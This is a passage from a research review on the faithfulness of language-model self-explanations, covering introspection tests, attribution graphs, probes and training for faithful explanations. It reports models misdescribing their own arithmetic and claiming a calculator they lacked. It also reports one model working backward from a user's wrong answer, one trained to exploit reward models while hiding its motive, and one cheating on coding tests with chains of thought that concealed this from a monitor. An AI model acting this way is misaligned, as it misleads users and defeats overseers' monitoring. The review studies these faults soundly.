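The other measure came from asking the model which sentence was better English. If models can introspect, a model's stated preferences should follow its own probabilities more closely than they follow the probabilities of a very similar model.

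Suppose, with invented numbers, that model A's stated preferences correlate at 0.20 with its own probabilities, 0.20 with its twin's and 0.15 with an unrelated model's. A researcher who compared A only with the unrelated model would conclude that A had privileged access, but A's equal correlation with its twin shows that similarity is enough to explain the difference.

Song and colleagues found that a model's stated grammatical preferences matched its own probabilities slightly better than those of unrelated models, but not significantly better than those of closely related models. The advantage disappeared once they adjusted for similarity between models. Even within one model, the correlation between stated preferences and those measured from probabilities never exceeded 0.25. A second experiment, in which the models chose the next word in normal, nonsensical and random text, also showed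 no advantage after this adjustment.

The twins in the grammar experiment had almost interchangeable probabilities, so there may have been hardly any difference to detect. However, models also showed no significant advantage over related models with different final training, whose probabilities differed measurably from their own.

These results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Both groups found little or no self-knowledge in models without special training. Binder and colleagues then trained models to predict their own behavior and found that they outperformed unrelated models at this, while Song and colleagues did no such training. The two groups also asked different kinds of questions. A model can answer a question about the second letter of its output by working out the output, but it may answer a question about grammar with different knowledge from what it uses to write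 sentences. Song and colleagues acknowledge that introspection might still appear in larger commercial models or in other settings.

### A stricter definition of introspection

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that privileged access, even if established, would not be enough for introspection. They also require second-order computation, in which a model represents something about its own internal states instead of merely using them. Using them is not enough because every output of a network depends on its internal states, including outputs nobody calls introspection, such as a verdict on a film review.

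They compare this with two kinds of computer program. An ordinary program uses the values in its memory, while a reflective one can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them. MYCIN's WHY command was reflective in roughly this sense, because it retrieved and printed the rule the program was using.

Singh and colleagues accept that the models in "Looking Inward" had privileged access. But a model that simulates its own answer only runs its normal computation and reads the result, so it need not represent anything about that computation.

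Singh and colleagues did not rerun that experiment, but they tested other claims of introspection and found simpler explanations. In one earlier study, researchers showed a model sentences with labels computed from its own internal activations, and the model then labelled new sentences correctly. Singh and colleagues found that a small classifier could do as well using only the words. When they based the labels on an arbitrary pattern in the activations, unrelated to what the sentences meant, the model did little better than always choosing the most common label.

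The dispute is therefore partly about what counts as introspection. Accurate self-knowledge from simulation may be enough for someone who wants to predict a model's behavior, but not for someone who wants the reasons for its answers. None of these experiments tests a model's reports of its reasons against what happened inside it.

### Asking what would change the answer

Researchers can also ask the model to alter the question, rather than have an observer predict the answer to an altered one. After the model answers, they ask it for the smallest edit to the input that would reverse its answer. They then run the model afresh on the edited input to see whether the answer changes. In the two-test task, changing either one of the results would be correct.

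Barceló and colleagues proved that finding the smallest such change is a hard problem for networks in general, so models may well fail at it. Two papers at the EMNLP conference in 2025 examined edits of this kind. Harry Mayne, who later led the study of 18 models, was first author of one of them, *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*.

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos et al., 2026) tested ten open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. The models judged whether film reviews were positive and whether one sentence followed from another, then edited the text to reverse their judgment. Each doubling of a model's size raised the share of successful edits by about 12 percentage points. The edits generally stayed close to the original text, but the researchers did not check whether smaller edits would have worked.

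An easy task doesn't require much self-knowledge. Changing "wonderful" to "dreadful" will reverse almost any system's classification of a short film review, so a model can succeed by knowing what makes reviews positive. Comparing a model's edits with another model's would have helped to separate knowledge of the task from self-knowledge, but Kalyvas and colleagues did not do this.

Kalyvas and colleagues also asked the models to identify the key evidence before editing. The edits became smaller and overlapped more with passages that people had marked as important, but they reversed the answer less often. The instruction therefore made the explanations more plausible but less faithful. The researchers regard successful edits as useful evidence about a model's behavior, but not as direct access to its reasoning.

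### Random variation between runs

All of these tests compare answers from separate runs, and a language model can answer the same question differently each time. *From Plausible to Actionable* argues that a single run is not definitive evidence about whether an explanation is faithful. The explanation may also change between runs, and even removing a comma from the prompt can alter the answer. The paper raises this objection to tests that delete or change parts of the input and sets simulatability aside, but the problem also affects simulatability tests.

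Suppose a model answers "yes" to the second question in 60% of runs and "no" in the rest. Nobody can expect to predict the answer in a single run with more than 60% accuracy, however good the explanation is, but every wrong prediction still lowers the explanation's score.

Mayne and colleagues estimated the effect of random variation by running two models many times on the same questions. They then calculated the score of an ideal observer who always knew each model's most common answer. This observer would reach a normalized gain of 77.8% for Qwen 3 32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B, compared with the 35.6% and 34.9% that real observers achieved. Random variation therefore explains about a third of Qwen's shortfall from a perfect score and about a seventh of Gemma's. They also reworded the instructions to Qwen in three ways, and its score on the three datasets they used stayed between 26.3%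 and 29.9%.

The objection is stronger against individual examples. The main experiment used one answer per question, so GPT-5.2's choice to swerve could have been partly due to chance. In another crash scenario, with five deaths either way, GPT-5.2 wrote that it had picked one outcome arbitrarily. If that was true, the explanation was faithful but did not help predict the model's next choice. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that only repeated runs could settle such a case.

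### Good predictions from a wrong account of the process

An explanation can predict a model's answers perfectly and still describe the wrong process. The tree in the two-test task, for example, predicts every output of the network but describes steps the network doesn't take. The problem is harder to detect when a model writes the explanation. The model may reach an answer by one process, then use general knowledge about heart disease or employees to explain it. If that knowledge also shaped the answer, the explanation will predict related answers well even though it is a rationalization. Nisbett and Wilson similarly noted that people can name the right cause of a choice just because it is the obvious one.

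The tests also cover only cases similar to each original question. When Mayne and colleagues allowed the paired records to differ in up to five attributes, the gain from Qwen 3 32B's explanations fell. An explanation that works for similar patients may therefore predict the model's behavior poorly for very different ones.

A faithful record of a model's steps may be less useful for predicting its answers than a summary. Mayne and colleagues compared the explanations that Qwen 3 models wrote for users with the chains of thought the models produced before answering. Observers predicted the models' answers better from the explanations, which averaged 135 words, than from the chains of thought, which averaged 722. The important factors may have been easier to find in the shorter text.

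## Comparisons of explanations with the computation inside the model

An explanation can predict a model's answers and still describe the wrong process. Researchers need a separate account of what happened inside the network to detect this.

### Tools for reading a network

Because of superposition, single units are a poor guide to what a layer represents. A sparse dictionary is a second, wider network that describes a layer's activity using a few features from a long list. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a type called a transcoder. It works on a transformer's MLP layers, which process each token separately, and learns to predict a layer's output from its input. In simplified form:

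a = JumpReLU(Ex)

ŷ = Da

loss = |ŷ − y|² + λ × (penalty for active features)

Here x is the layer's input, y is its real output and ŷ is the prediction. E and D are tables of learned weights. Each number in a is the strength of one feature, and JumpReLU sets it to zero unless it passes a threshold. The penalty keeps most features at zero. The largest dictionary for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024, has 30 million features, of which about a hundred are typically active at any token. Researchers name each feature by reading passages that activate it.

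The preference for few features is an assumption that can produce a wrong reading. In the toy model's pentagon, chess and rain together look like a weaker insulin signal, so a dictionary trained to use few features will represent them as insulin. Barez and colleagues list other faults of trained dictionaries. Some features never activate, some duplicate each other, some concepts are split across several features, and training from a different random starting point can produce different features.

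An attribution graph shows which features influenced which others, and the output, on one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues build it on a substitute model in which the transcoder replaces the MLP layers. They add an error term wherever the transcoder's prediction is off, so the substitute matches the real model exactly on that prompt. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. The influences on a feature then add up, and their sum determines its activation. The graph shows each influence as an arrow, whose size is the first feature's activation times the weight between the two features. A short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a program removes about nine tenths of the nodes, which loses about 20% of the behavior the graph explains. A person then sorts the remaining nodes into named groups.

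Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the attribution graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to produce the answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) tested this by replacing the Texas features in the real model with features for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". The graph also contains a direct path from Dallas to Austin, which the model uses alongside the two-step route.

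Such tests are necessary because a substitute can give the right output by the wrong mechanism. Without the error terms, the best substitute for a small research model chose the same next token as the model in only 50% of cases, on text where the model was right but less than 80% confident. Adding the error terms removes this mismatch, but people can't interpret them. Because the attention patterns are frozen, a graph also can't show why the model drew on one word and not another.

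Researchers can also train a probe to detect one chosen fact in the activations. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) uses a simple probe for yes-or-no questions. The researchers average the activations for questions that the model goes on to answer "yes", do the same for "no", and subtract the second average from the first. The result is a direction, and the probe scores a new question by how closely its activations point in that direction.

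Probes take much less work than graphs, but they find only what a researcher thinks to look for, and the model may not use the information they find. For instance, the activations for a patient's record might reveal whether its author used British spelling, even if the spelling doesn't affect the diagnosis. Ye and colleagues note that a probe may fail because the information is missing or just because it is in a form that a simple classifier can't read. In the two-test network, for example, h1 equals 1 when exactly one test is positive and in no other case, but no single cutoff on h1 separates that case from the others.

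### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues traced how the model adds two-digit numbers and found two paths running in parallel:

```
size:         about 36 + about 60     ->  near 92
last digit:   ends in 6 + ends in 9   ->  ends in 5
combined:     95
```

The last-digit path uses features that act as a memorized table of one-digit sums. The size path only needs to give a rough estimate because numbers ending in 5 are 10 apart. If the estimate is off by less than 5, the closest number ending in 5 is the correct sum.

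The researchers then asked the model for the sum in one word and, after it answered, asked how it got there. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens to get 9. The researchers also traced the answer in this conversation and found the same features as when the prompt contained only the sum, so the model had not switched to the school method for the longer prompt.

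The explanation is partly right, since 6 and 9 do determine the last digit. But nothing in the graph corresponds to carrying, and the explanation leaves out the estimate of the sum's size. A simulatability test would not detect the error, because a reader who believed the explanation would correctly predict every sum that the model gets right.

Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learns the skill and the description through different processes. During training, it predicts the answers to many sums, and the algorithm strengthens whatever internal method makes the right digits more likely. It also predicts many explanations of addition, written by people who carry the one. Neither process rewards agreement between the explanation and the method. An accurate description of the two paths would have been a poor prediction of what a person would write. Nisbett and Wilson give a similar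 account of human explanations, in which people draw on a shared theory of what causes such choices.

The model also uses this skill where a user might not expect arithmetic. The feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 is active when the model predicts the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. That volume dates from 1995, which is 1959 + 36. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the model predicted 1998.

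### Other accounts of addition

Other researchers describe addition in language models geometrically. In 2025, Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark proposed that several models store each number on a helix, which combines a straight line for its size with circles for its remainders, and add by combining two helices into a third. Goodfire cites their work among earlier findings of circular features. In its own account of Llama 3.1 8B, 36 + 59 would involve these remainders:

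| Circle (divide by) | 36 | 59 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 10 | 6 | 9 | 5 |
| 100 | 36 | 59 | 95 |

The last row would be enough if the model could read the largest circle precisely. Goodfire thinks it can't, because neighboring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart on that circle, and thinks the smaller circles help tell them apart. Similarly, one path in Claude finds the approximate size and another finds the exact last digit.

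The accounts differ on how a model gets the last digit. Claude appears to look up the pair 6 and 9 in a table, while a model that uses circles could add angles. If the ten digits are spaced evenly around a circle, 6 lies at 216 degrees and 9 at 324. They add up to 540 degrees, a full turn plus 180, which is the position of 5. The models may use different methods, but the difference could also come from the sparse dictionary, which breaks everything into separate features and so could make a smooth circle look like a table. None of the accounts includes a carried digit, so they agree on the point that matters for Claude's explanation.

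### Diagnoses and their stated reasons

Some explanations match the model's computation more closely. Lindsey and colleagues gave the model the case of a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, abdominal pain, a headache and abnormal liver tests, and asked which other symptom a doctor should check for. It chose visual disturbances and explained that the case suggested preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The prompt did not mention preeclampsia, but features representing it were active before the model answered. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model instead suggested asking about decreased appetite, a symptom that fits a gallbladder problem.

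The diagnosis in the explanation was therefore a real step towards the answer. The graph also showed that pregnancy contributed most to the diagnosis, followed by blood pressure, and that the other findings contributed much less.

In another, less clear case, the model suggested asking a man with fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles about chest pain. One reason it gave was that chest pain could indicate an immediately life-threatening heart condition. The graph contained features for that condition, but the researchers could not tell what had activated them or whether the danger had influenced the choice of question.

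### Written steps that are real, invented or worked out backwards

The same researchers examined three examples of written mathematics. When the model needed the square root of 0.64, the graph showed that it got its answer by computing the square root of 64, so it had performed the step it wrote down.

In the second example, the model needed the cosine of 23423, which it can't compute directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had no access to one. The graph contained no sign of a calculation, and the model appeared to be guessing.

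In the third case, the model had to find the same cosine and multiply it by 5, and the user said they had worked it out by hand and got 4. The model gave the cosine as 0.8. According to the graph, it got this number by working backward from the user's answer, dividing 4 by 5. The cosine is about 0.755 (with the angle in radians), so a reader who checked the step to one decimal place would not notice the error.

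Two further experiments support this interpretation. Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 moved the model away from 0.8. When the researchers changed the answer the user suggested, the model's steps in the cosine problem consistently led to the new suggestion, but in the square root problem it always found that the square root of 64 is 8.

Tests that alter the written reasoning could miss the backward step. Changing the 0.8 would probably change the final answer, even though the model derived 0.8 from an answer it already had.

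The evidence for guessing is weaker because it depends on not finding any computation. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that the model might have done some computation that their method missed, such as favoring certain digits because cosines are often close to 1 or −1. They also chose these examples with a clear idea of what they would find. The graph did not explain why the model used the user's answer.

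In another experiment, they had an even stronger expectation of what they would find, because they knew that other researchers had trained the model to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. An auditor who did not know this would have had a harder job. The training data claimed, for example, that reward models prefer poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. Those researchers had also penalized the model for mentioning the flaws, so its explanations left out its motive. Yet a feature for the flaws was active in all 100 short conversations tested, and in only one of the same 100 texts without the conversational format. Suppressing this and related features cut the probability of the extra verse from about 48% to 12%.

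### Answers that probes can read early

On easy questions, Boppana and colleagues could get a model's answer, both with probes and by forcing it to answer early, well before a monitor could tell the answer from the chain of thought. They call this gap "performativity", as the text often reads as if the model is still working out its answer. The invented numbers below illustrate the patterns they found on easy and hard questions.

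| Share of chain written | Easy question: probe | Easy question: monitor | Hard question: probe | Hard question: monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 88% | 30% | 35% | 30% |
| Half | 91% | 60% | 58% | 54% |
| End | 95% | 95% | 80% | 80% |

For the easy question, the probe is accurate almost immediately, while the monitor needs most of the text to reach the same accuracy. For the hard question, both improve as the reasoning develops. To distinguish these patterns, Boppana and colleagues compared the initial gap in accuracy and the rate at which each method improved.

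On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, probes and forced answers were accurate from the beginning of the chain of thought. On harder science questions, the probe and the monitor improved at more similar rates.

With a probe alone, researchers could mistake the model's first guess for a decision. If the first guess usually matches the final answer, a probe that reads the guess will score well even if the model would have changed its answer after finding a problem. The forced answers help because they show what the model would answer if it had to stop.

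"Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought" applies its probe even earlier, at the colon after "Let's think step by step", before the model has written any reasoning. The researchers randomly assign "yes" and "no" to options A and B, so the probe can't succeed just by detecting a preference for one letter. They score the probe by AUC, the ranking measure from the pneumonia study, on which 0.5 is no better than guessing.

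If a probe can detect a model's answer before the reasoning begins, that is evidence of when the model reached the answer, but it doesn't show why. The reasons the model gives could still be the real ones, even if phrases such as "let me consider each option" may misrepresent when it decided.

### Representations that a model can put into words

A model's explanation might omit a factor because the model cannot put that part of its computation into words. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) looked for representations that a model can put into words.

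Gurnee and colleagues use a tool called the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a system changes when each input changes slightly. The lens measures how an internal activation affects the model's later words, averaged over many contexts, according to MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026). For example, if strengthening one pattern makes "France" more likely to appear in many different texts, the model is ready to express that pattern as "France". The researchers call the set of such representations the J-space. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) places it in a band of intermediate layers.

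A summary of the work, *A global emergent workspace in language models (J-space)*, reports that the model can use one such representation for many purposes. Once "France" is active, the model can recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers blocked the J-space, Claude still conversed normally but lost what the summary calls "higher-order cognitive functions". Fluency, grammar and the recall of simple facts mostly did not depend on the J-space. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares this with the brain, where a person can access a deliberate plan but not the activity that adjusts their posture.

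If this is right, a model has no direct way to report much of what shapes its text. If asked why it chose a grammatical form, it would have to give a reason it had learned from other people's writing, as it did when it described carrying the one. It may also be unable to report the estimate "near 92" directly, since that estimate has to influence the answer without making the model write 92. Training might teach a model to describe some of these representations.

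A representation in the J-space is not guaranteed to appear in an explanation either. The lens finds what the model is ready to put into words, so the J-space may make a faithful explanation possible. It may not make one likely, because hint tests show that models often leave out information they could easily have mentioned.

The lens selects representations by their effect on the model's words, so it is unsurprising that the model can express them. The finding that the same representations support flexible reasoning is more informative. A lens of this kind could also miss a concept that takes a whole sentence to express. The study was not independent, because Anthropic was studying its own model. The commentary by the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache was not fully independent either, because they discussed the work with one of its authors over several rounds, and the report changed partly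 in response to their questions.

### How reliable the internal account is

An attribution graph used to check a model's explanation is itself an explanation constructed by researchers, and it may also be unfaithful. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published successful cases, and even those captured a small fraction of what the model was doing. The addition example therefore shows that a model can misdescribe its method, but not how often this happens.

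Changing features in the real model provides better evidence than the graph alone, though the changes are often unnatural. To make Claude produce synonyms instead of antonyms, the researchers had to activate the synonym features at six times their normal strength. Some checks are also guaranteed to succeed, because the method holds the features in earlier layers at chosen values, which forces the direct effects there to match the graph. The researchers therefore give the most weight to changes in the model's output.

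Different tools can also produce different accounts of the same behavior. GPT-2 Small, an early language model, completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. In 2023, Michael Hanna and colleagues found units in the model that promote years after the starting year and suppress years before it. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* applied a dictionary of 589,824 features to the same model and task. Some features clearly responded to larger numbers, but the most influential one promoted high numbers almost regardless of the starting year, so it could promote 62 even when the war began in 1790. Another responded only to starting years ending in 06 to 14 and promoted numbers from about 10 to 30.

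Both accounts could be correct if many narrow features together do what Hanna's units appeared to do. The methods also differed, since Goodfire chose its features from a single prompt while Hanna's group combined results from many prompts. But the disagreement resembles the 85 circuits in the small logic network and the misleading circuits that Drori found in sparse models. More than one circuit can fit the same behavior, so an explanation might match one circuit and contradict another.

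A correct graph is useful only if its labels identify the mechanism. Annotating one by hand can take a researcher one to two hours, so in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had GPT-5 mini describe and group the features of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model. For 97 of 100 questions like the one about Dallas, the groups included the intermediate state or country. The method placed 60.2% of the dictionary's features in named groups, but only 21.6% of the model's own units. Many of those units are harder to name, though Arora and colleagues may be right that single units give an equally compact circuit.

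Addition exposed a bigger problem. On about 200 sums, the program produced 1,885 groups, and another language model sorted their names:

| What the name describes | Groups | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Visible text, such as a digit or plus sign | 1,228 | 65% |
| Producing a number | 542 | 29% |
| An arithmetic mechanism | 12 | 1% |
| Something else | 103 | 5% |

These labels still did well on automatic tests. Given a group's description and ten feature descriptions, a language model picked the feature that belonged to the group 87% of the time (chance is 10%). Patel and colleagues conclude that such tests measure whether a group is coherent, not whether it reveals how the model works.

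The result concerns one automated method on one small model. The method used only descriptions of the features and ignored their positions in the network and their effects on one another, which human annotators can take into account. But a researcher who had only these labels could not have checked a claim that the model carried the one.

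## Experiments that train models to explain themselves

Claude 3.5 Haiku probably described carrying the one because its training never rewarded explanations for matching the method the model used. Several groups have since tried to add that reward. They need correct explanations to compare with the model's, and nobody can write those for an ordinary answer, so each group picked something about the model that the researchers could control or measure.

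### Stating preferences that researchers put in

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, chose the reasons themselves. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices for 100 imaginary shoppers. One, called Macbeth, always chose between two condos, another between two refrigerators, and so on. The two options differed on the same five attributes each time, and each shopper had five random weights between −100 and 100. The shopper preferred the option with the higher score:

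score = w₁ × a₁ + w₂ × a₂ + ... + w₅ × a₅

where each a is an attribute's value on a common scale. If Macbeth's weight is 80 for ceiling height and −40 for floor area, he prefers a small condo with high ceilings to a large one with low ceilings. The models saw 50 of each shopper's choices but never the weights.

The researchers then had the models make 50 new choices per shopper and inferred from these choices which weights the models were using. In separate conversations, they asked the models to imagine making such a choice and to report only the weights. The table gives the correlation between the reported and inferred weights.

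| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, without the preferences | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After learning the preferences | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After also practising reports on other shoppers | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The original models did badly because random weights can't be guessed from common sense. The trained models couldn't have inferred the weights by rereading their own choices either, since those were in other conversations. For the last row, Plunkett and colleagues trained the models on correct reports for half of the shoppers and tested them on the other half, then swapped the halves. A correlation of 0.54 means the reports account for about 29% of the variation in the weights, and 0.74 means about 55%.

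The practice also helped the models describe preferences that nobody had instilled in them. Singh and colleagues report that, in kinds of decision that no training had covered, the correlation for the models' own preferences rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. This result is less secure because those preferences aren't random. If a model likes bright apartments for the same reasons that most people do, it can report that preference from general knowledge.

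Singh and colleagues consider this the most carefully controlled positive result of its kind, but point out that a model may have stored a fact such as "Macbeth likes high ceilings" while it learned to choose for him. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. The model's report would then be true, but it wouldn't describe how the model made any particular choice. The "real" weights are also inferred from the model's choices rather than read from inside the network, so they are a readable but limited substitute for it. Still, someone who wants to know what a model tends to favor could use such a report, whatever its source.

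### Describing features and predicting experiments

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, took their correct answers from tools that look inside a model or intervene on it. They trained "explainer" models on three kinds of question:

- What sort of text activates this feature? The answers came from Neuronpedia, a public database of dictionary features with labels that a language model wrote after reading passages that activate them.
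- The model is completing "Paris is the capital of". If its activations at one word, in a block of layers, are replaced with those from "Rome is the capital of", does its answer change, and to what? The researchers made the replacement and recorded the result.
- A multiple-choice question ends with "Hint: The answer is B". Without the hint, would the model's answer change, and to what? The researchers ran the question both ways.

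For the first two questions, the researchers inserted the feature or the activation into the explainer's prompt where the numbers for a word normally go. The table shows how well different explainers described the features of Llama 3.1 8B. The first score is a language model's rating of how closely the description matches the label. The second is for whole activations, which have no labels, and measures how well the description predicts where the activation is strong. Both scores are out of 100.

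| Explainer | Features | Whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (the model itself) | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B (its predecessor) | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct (trained further for chat) | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, with activations translated first | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Copying the label of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |
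| Llama 3.1 8B without training (best of five tries) | 40.1 | 43.3 |

Training clearly helped, and Llama 3.1 8B explained itself better than Qwen or a Llama model almost nine times its size explained it. It also needed less data. When trained on 1,024 features per layer (0.8% of those available), it reached 71% to 89% of its final scores, while Qwen reached 24% to 66% of its own final scores, which were lower.

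Li and colleagues take this as evidence of privileged access. But Llama 3 8B, a different model, did just as well. Its activations are nearly the same as those of Llama 3.1 8B, and Li and colleagues found that explainers did better the more closely their activations resembled the target's. As with the near-twins in the grammar experiments, being similar to the model is enough to do well.

Singh and colleagues reply that the advantage follows from the architecture, so no separate act of introspection is needed to explain it. A model already works in its own representational space, whereas any other model first has to learn what the same numbers mean. The two rows for the 70B model support this explanation. The 70B model's score rose by 10 points on features and more than doubled on whole activations when the researchers first fitted a translation between the two models' activations.

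The reply doesn't cover everything, though. For the other two questions, the model studied was Qwen3 8B, and the table gives the share of completely correct answers.

| Question | Qwen explaining itself | Llama 3.1 8B explaining Qwen | Qwen without training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced activations | 64.0% | 54.1% | 5.0% |
| Removed hint | 83.4% | 58.1% | 8.9% |

The hint question involves only text, so difficulty interpreting another model's activations can't explain why Llama scored 25 percentage points lower. A likelier reason is that Qwen can find its answer without the hint by simply answering the question, as models seem to do when they predict their own outputs, while Llama has to predict another model's answer. Even the question about replaced activations mostly didn't require reading them, because Qwen still got 59.9% right when the researchers left the inserted activation out of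 its prompt.

So the trained model may be able to predict its own answers without using information about how it produced them. The hint result is still useful. Before training, Qwen predicted that removing the hint would change its answer in only 8.6% of cases, but removing it changed 929 of the 1,395 test answers. Training on about 12,600 examples corrected most of this underestimate. However, a user would have to ask about the hint specifically, and this experiment doesn't show that Qwen would mention it unprompted.

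Li and colleagues trained a copy of the model to explain the original, and training may have changed the copy's computation, so the copy isn't necessarily explaining itself. The labels used as correct answers were also often poor. When the researchers reviewed 100 descriptions that had received the lowest rating, only about 28% were unexplained mistakes by the explainer, while in about 44% the original label was vague or wrong. For one feature that responds to phrases such as "rather than", the label was about technical terms in computing, and the explainer gave the better description. An explainer can improve on labels whose faults are random, but it would probably copy a fault that all the labels share. For example, if the automated labels for addition mostly name digits and plus signs, a model trained on them will learn to do the same.

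### Mentioning an influence only if there was one

A reward for mentioning hints would soon produce a model that mentions them even in prompts that contain none. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, therefore also rewarded explanations for leaving out words that hadn't changed the model's answer. In their example, they ask a model why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report, and it answers that Jordan wanted to be helpful. They then change the question to say that Jordan "secretly" stayed late, and ask again. If the answer changes, the explanation earns 1 for mentioning "secretly" and 0 for leaving it out. If the answer stays the same, the rewards are reversed.

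They used two kinds of insertion, random words like this one and opinions such as "My teacher believes the answer is C", where the suggested answer was always wrong. The test measured the correlation between influence and mention. With invented numbers, suppose that 500 insertions change the answer and 500 don't:

| | Mentioned | Not mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Answer changed | 400 | 100 |
| Answer unchanged | 100 | 400 |

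correlation = (400 × 400 − 100 × 100) ÷ (500 × 500) = 0.6

A model that mentions every insertion, or none, gets no credit on this measure. The results below are for reinforcement learning on two 8-billion-parameter models.

| Insertion | Model | Before | After | New datasets, before | New datasets, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion | Llama 3.1 | 0.04 | 0.66 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| Opinion | Qwen3 | 0.06 | 0.61 | 0.05 | 0.69 |
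| Random word | Llama 3.1 | 0.05 | 0.54 | −0.07 | 0.07 |
| Random word | Qwen3 | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.09 |

The gains are large on questions like those in training. On new datasets they held up for opinions, especially in Qwen, and almost vanished for random words. Training on one kind of insertion did little for the other. The one exception was Llama, which scored 0.18 on random words after training on opinions. (The paper's text describes this transfer in the opposite direction, but its own table of results shows it this way round.)

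The difference may arise because opinions allow a shortcut. The model wrote its explanation after seeing its answer, and the suggested answer was always wrong, so it would usually be right if it followed the rule "mention the teacher if my answer is the teacher's answer". An outsider could apply the same rule without knowing anything about the model. No such rule works for "secretly". Cheah and colleagues don't test this explanation, but it fits the pattern in the table.

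They did check for cruder tricks. The explanations became shorter, particularly when they left the insertion out, but they didn't copy more of the prompt. The training also made the models modestly better at answering whether an insertion had changed their decision, though it hadn't rewarded those answers. Models trained only to answer that question with "yes" or "no" learned to do so but still failed to mention the insertion in their explanations, which suggests that recognizing an influence and disclosing it are separate skills.

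Before training, the researchers determined which insertions mattered, but the trained models may no longer respond to the same ones. The researchers detected mentions by matching words, so an explanation that said "the word 'secretly' made no difference" would count as disclosing the word's influence. They also didn't check whether training made the explanations better at predicting the models' other answers, or made the answers less accurate.

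### Rewarding text for the information it carries

In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) tried a reward that doesn't require a planted cause. They regard a chain of thought as another learned representation, expressed in words. Training shapes it to help produce a good answer, but nothing guarantees that it also keeps the information a reader needs.

Their reward is based on mutual information, which is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Here it is how much the chain of thought helps to predict the model's output, beyond what the prompt already gives away. The model writes several chains and outputs for the same prompt. Leaving out an adjustment for length, the reward for one of them is

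reward = log(probability of the output after its own chain ÷ average probability of that output after all the chains)

Suppose a model writes four chains, and one output has a probability of 80% after its own chain and 10%, 10% and 20% after the others. The average is 30%, so the reward is log₂(0.8 ÷ 0.3), or about 1.4 bits. If all four chains are vague and the output has a probability of 30% after each, the reward is zero.

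Chains that are already informative get no extra reward for improving further, so training focuses on the least informative ones. A penalty also discourages the model from changing which outputs tend to follow a given chain. Without this penalty, the model could get the reward by inventing a private code.

In one experiment, the researchers first made GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning harder to follow by training it to write shorter chains of thought. Another language model rated how complete and readable the chains were on a scale from 0 to 4, and the average on hard science questions fell from 3.79 to 3.48. The new training recovered 56% of that loss while keeping 80% of the reduction in length. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 24% of the loss. The ratings measure whether a chain contains enough reasoning to reach the answer, not whether the model used that reasoning.

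A second experiment began with a small model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. Its code passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones, and its chains of thought concealed the cheating from a monitor.

| | Cheated | Solved properly | Cheating the monitor caught | Honest work wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Information reward alone | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
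| With the penalty | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |

In 1,000 attempts, the original model would cheat 863 times and the monitor would miss about 851 of them. After the full training, the model would cheat 266 times and the monitor would miss about 167. Most of the drop in missed cheating comes from the model cheating less. Anwar and colleagues distinguish "revelation", in which the model's behavior stays the same but its text now shows it, from "replacement", in which both the text and the behavior change. Their reward doesn't favor either one. Replacement is welcome here, but it gives little evidence about whether the model has learned to describe itself.

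They also report gains for models that they hadn't damaged first, including better predictions of unsafe behavior from the chains.

### Why informative text can be false

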